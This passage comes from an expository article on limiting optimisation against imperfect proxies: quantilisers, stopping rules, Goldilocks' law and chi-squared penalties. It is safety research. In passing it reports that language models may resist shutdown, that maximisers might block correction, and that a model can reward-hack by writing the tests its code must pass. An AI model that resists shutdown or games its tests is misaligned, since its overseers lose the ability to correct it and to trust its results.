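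He suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the agent maximise it, and stop when true value starts to fall, then look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. But the rule may never reach the best state, and true value may fall from the first step.

Neth acknowledges that even the direction of change can be hard to know. The effects of optimisation may be delayed. A natural disaster or a hostile actor may also lower true value while the agent is doing good, and stopping the agent would then be a mistake.

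How much loss the rule prevents also depends on how much the agent optimises between checks. In the thin-spike example, someone who checked each time the optimising power doubled, at 50, 100 and 200, would see a slight dip and then a collapse.

The rule also needs an agent that lets people switch it off. Neth notes that this may fail, and that some evidence suggests current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers this problem easier to solve than constructing the best proxy for every state. That seems right, because one property of the agent would protect against many different errors in the proxy.

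### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that never looks for the single best action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

A **quantiliser** starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from the actions it kept, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what that person might do, as ranked by the proxy. If several actions tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides what remains of the fraction q among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

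Taylor's safety guarantee has a short proof. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) a cost that the proxy ignores and that is never negative. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each surviving probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Therefore

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and this holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. If a random base action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

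*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Picking at random is very likely safe, even if you don't trust any particular apple, but a maximiser might pick the rotten one.

Quantilization gets the highest expected proxy score possible for a given limit on how much any action's probability can rise. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this result to Taylor. It holds because, if no probability may rise by a factor of more than 1/q, raising the highest-scoring actions to that limit and dropping the rest maximises the expected score.

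### When the bound is useless

The bound gives no guarantee once the base risk reaches q, because 1/q times the risk is then at least 1. For example, the step counter's base distribution gives walking through the night a probability of 1 per cent.

| q | Probability of walking through the night | Expected health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.82 |
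| 0.05 | 20% | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.10 |

At q = 0.2, the quantiliser achieves better expected health than the Boltzmann optimiser did at any power listed in the earlier table. At q = 0.01, it does no better than a maximiser.

Quantilisers therefore handle some errors much better than others. In the thin-spike example, the states that score above 0.95 because of the spike make up about 0.016 per cent of the line. With a uniform base distribution and q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks one of them 1.6 per cent of the time, and the expected true value is 0.96. An omitted attribute is harder to handle because the actions that score well often sacrifice it. For example, if people already sleep too little whenever they walk a lot, the harm is common in the base distribution and concentrated among the top-ranked actions.

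The bound also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. A risk of one in ten thousand per decision can add up to 63 per cent over ten thousand independent decisions. If the agent quantilises each step of a plan separately, the factors of 1/q multiply, so three steps at q = 0.01 can make a particular plan a million times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

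*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but people have little experience of the tasks where a very capable agent would be most useful. The proof also assumes that any effects the proxy ignores can only be harmful. If ordinary actions have unmeasured benefits, the quantiliser may lose them, and the bound doesn't limit that loss.

Someone also has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold of its quantilising agent as given. Its open questions include when an agent could adjust the threshold itself as it learns about its environment.

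Cross and colleagues recommend quantilisers as one response to their existence theorems. They add that quantilisers might be easier to redirect once people discover an error, whereas a maximiser might try to prevent the correction.

### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues' information bound implies that a highly capable agent needs an enormous amount of information about human values to be safe. Their Goldilocks' law concerns an agent with very little information and limited capability.

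Let Π₀ be the set of policies that achieve the contemporary value V₀, the best expected true value possible without information, and let P₀ give each of them the same probability. The constrained agent chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where D is the KL divergence and λ, a positive number, is the optimisation pressure.

The law assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is a positive probability that the policies in Π₀ differ in expected true value, given the actual environment and the designer's actual wishes. Then for every K > 0, there are some λ > 0 and some proxy with at most K bits of information about the true value function for which the constrained agent's expected true value exceeds V₀.

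To prove this, Marklund and colleagues take the true value function, multiply it by a small number η and add independent random noise. A small enough η brings the information below K bits. They then show that as λ rises from zero, expected true value initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the policies in Π₀. That rate is positive, so some small λ gives an expected true value above V₀.

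The gain may be tiny. Suppose Π₀ contains two policies, one worth 0.5 and the other 0.7, and nobody knows in advance which is which. The variance is 0.01, so with η = 0.1 expected true value initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of λ.

A designer couldn't use the theorem to find the right constraint, because it establishes that a suitable λ exists but gives no formula for it, and the range of safe values depends on the true value function and the environment. The proof also uses a special proxy, built from the true value function and noise unrelated to it. If a single policy, such as doing nothing, is best without information, Π₀ has only one member and the law doesn't apply.

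The calculation behind the proof suggests a useful test. For an agent of this kind, a little optimisation helps exactly when the proxy and true value have a positive covariance under the base distribution. The step counter meets this condition, but the proxy for the railway junction with two switches has a covariance of −0.01 with true value, so even the gentlest optimisation does harm.

Marklund and colleagues note that developers already constrain their systems by keeping the trained policy close to a base policy and by stopping training early. They don't show that either method puts a system in the right range. Finding that range by trial would mean raising the optimisation pressure slowly while monitoring true value, which is the same as Neth's rule.

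### Stopping before the proxy misleads

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that doesn't require observing the true reward. It needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. If the agent's next step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it is at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction. The true reward can't fall if this sum is at most 90 degrees, so the rule stops training before a step that would make the sum exceed 90 degrees.

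The same geometry applies to the quarter disc, with a true value of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. The angle between their directions is about 37 degrees, so any step within 53 degrees of the proxy's direction is safe. The agent starts at a = b = 0.6, where the true value is 1.80, and moves along the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge at a = 0.67 and b = 0.74, where the true value is 2.08. It stops there because going further would mean following the edge, which is 74 degrees off the proxy's direction. Unlimited optimisation would have ended at a true value of 1.79.

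The guarantee holds only if the angle between the proxy and the truth is within the assumed limit. A designer who wrongly thought the proxy was within 10 degrees of the truth would let the agent continue until true value had fallen to 1.99. A cautious limit guards against the worst case, but it will often stop an agent that would have gone on improving, since more optimisation never lowered true reward in most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

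### Staying where the proxy is correlated with true value

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) assume that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a base policy visits. This correlation is easier to estimate than an angle. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

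Their remedy limits the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy:

χ² = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend in situation x. If we measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

This is because the proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a change of policy with divergence χ² can raise its average by at most √χ² · √(1 − r²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

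A quantiliser is a convenient example because its chi-squared divergence from the base distribution is 1/q − 1. The next table covers the case where proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9.

| q | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

The guarantee is strongest when the quantiliser keeps about a fifth of the base distribution. At q = 0.01 the bound no longer rules out a loss, although a loss need not happen. The bound is a more informative version of Goldilocks' law, since a designer who knows r can use it to calculate a safe amount of optimisation. It also explains how a proxy with a correlation of 0.96 could do harm in the earlier example with light-tailed error. The harm appeared when selection kept one state in 300,000, which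 is far too small a fraction for that correlation to guarantee anything.

The chi-squared penalty also blocks the exploit that defeats a KL penalty when scores have a heavy tail. In the earlier power-law example, the change with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty in several settings, including the training of language models on human feedback. The correlation still has to be estimated. People can do this by judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which takes much less work than judging everything that an optimised agent might do. But a sample can miss rare situations that would change the estimate, such as a disaster with an enormous negative value.

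### What each remedy needs and costs

| Remedy | What people must know or control | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding omitted attributes fixed | How to leave all of them unchanged, and the true value of the counted ones | Each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value | Improvements that need a change in an omitted attribute |
| Counting the most sensitive attributes | Which attributes these are at every check; an efficient and slow agent | True value rises between checks | Speed, and sometimes the last part of the gain |
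| Trading the most and least sensitive | The same ranking, with all other attributes fixed | Convergence to the best state | Speed |
| Stopping when things get worse | Whether true value is falling, and why; an agent that allows it | Optimisation stops once people notice harm | Gains that come after a temporary dip |
| Quantiliser | A trusted base distribution and a suitable q | Expected cost at most 1/q times the base level | Actions that the base distribution almost never produces |
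| Constraint as in Goldilocks' law | A suitable proxy and λ, with no method for finding them | Some combination beats the contemporary value | Most of what a more capable agent could achieve |
| Stopping by angle | An upper limit on the proxy's angle to the true reward | True reward doesn't fall | Gains beyond the stopping point |
| Chi-squared penalty | The proxy's correlation with true reward under a base policy | A lower limit on true reward | Behaviour far from the base policy |

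These methods may go unused if they reduce performance too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the intuition that an agent needs more optimisation to discover a reward hack than to find the intended behaviour. It nevertheless predicts that limiting optimisation won't be worth the lost performance, because doing so weakens the agent's planning and execution in general. This prediction isn't based on measurements, but the concern is real because a company that limits its own system may lose customers to one that doesn't.

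The same document describes a more selective limit, on how far ahead the agent plans. In *myopic* training, outcomes beyond a short horizon don't affect what the agent learns, so it has no incentive to start a scheme that would bring reward only later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this with feedback from an overseer who approves or disapproves of each step. They found that the combination can prevent reward hacks that take several steps, including in a programming task where a language model writes tests before the code that has to pass them. It doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, and the agent will carry out a good long-term plan only if the overseer can recognise its first steps as good.

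Marklund and colleagues likewise regard reducing risk without sacrificing capability as an open problem. Their candidate solution is an agent that keeps learning what people want while it acts, by receiving their feedback, asking them questions and observing the world around it. Its designer would then need to supply less information in advance. They have not yet proved when such an agent would avoid catastrophe.
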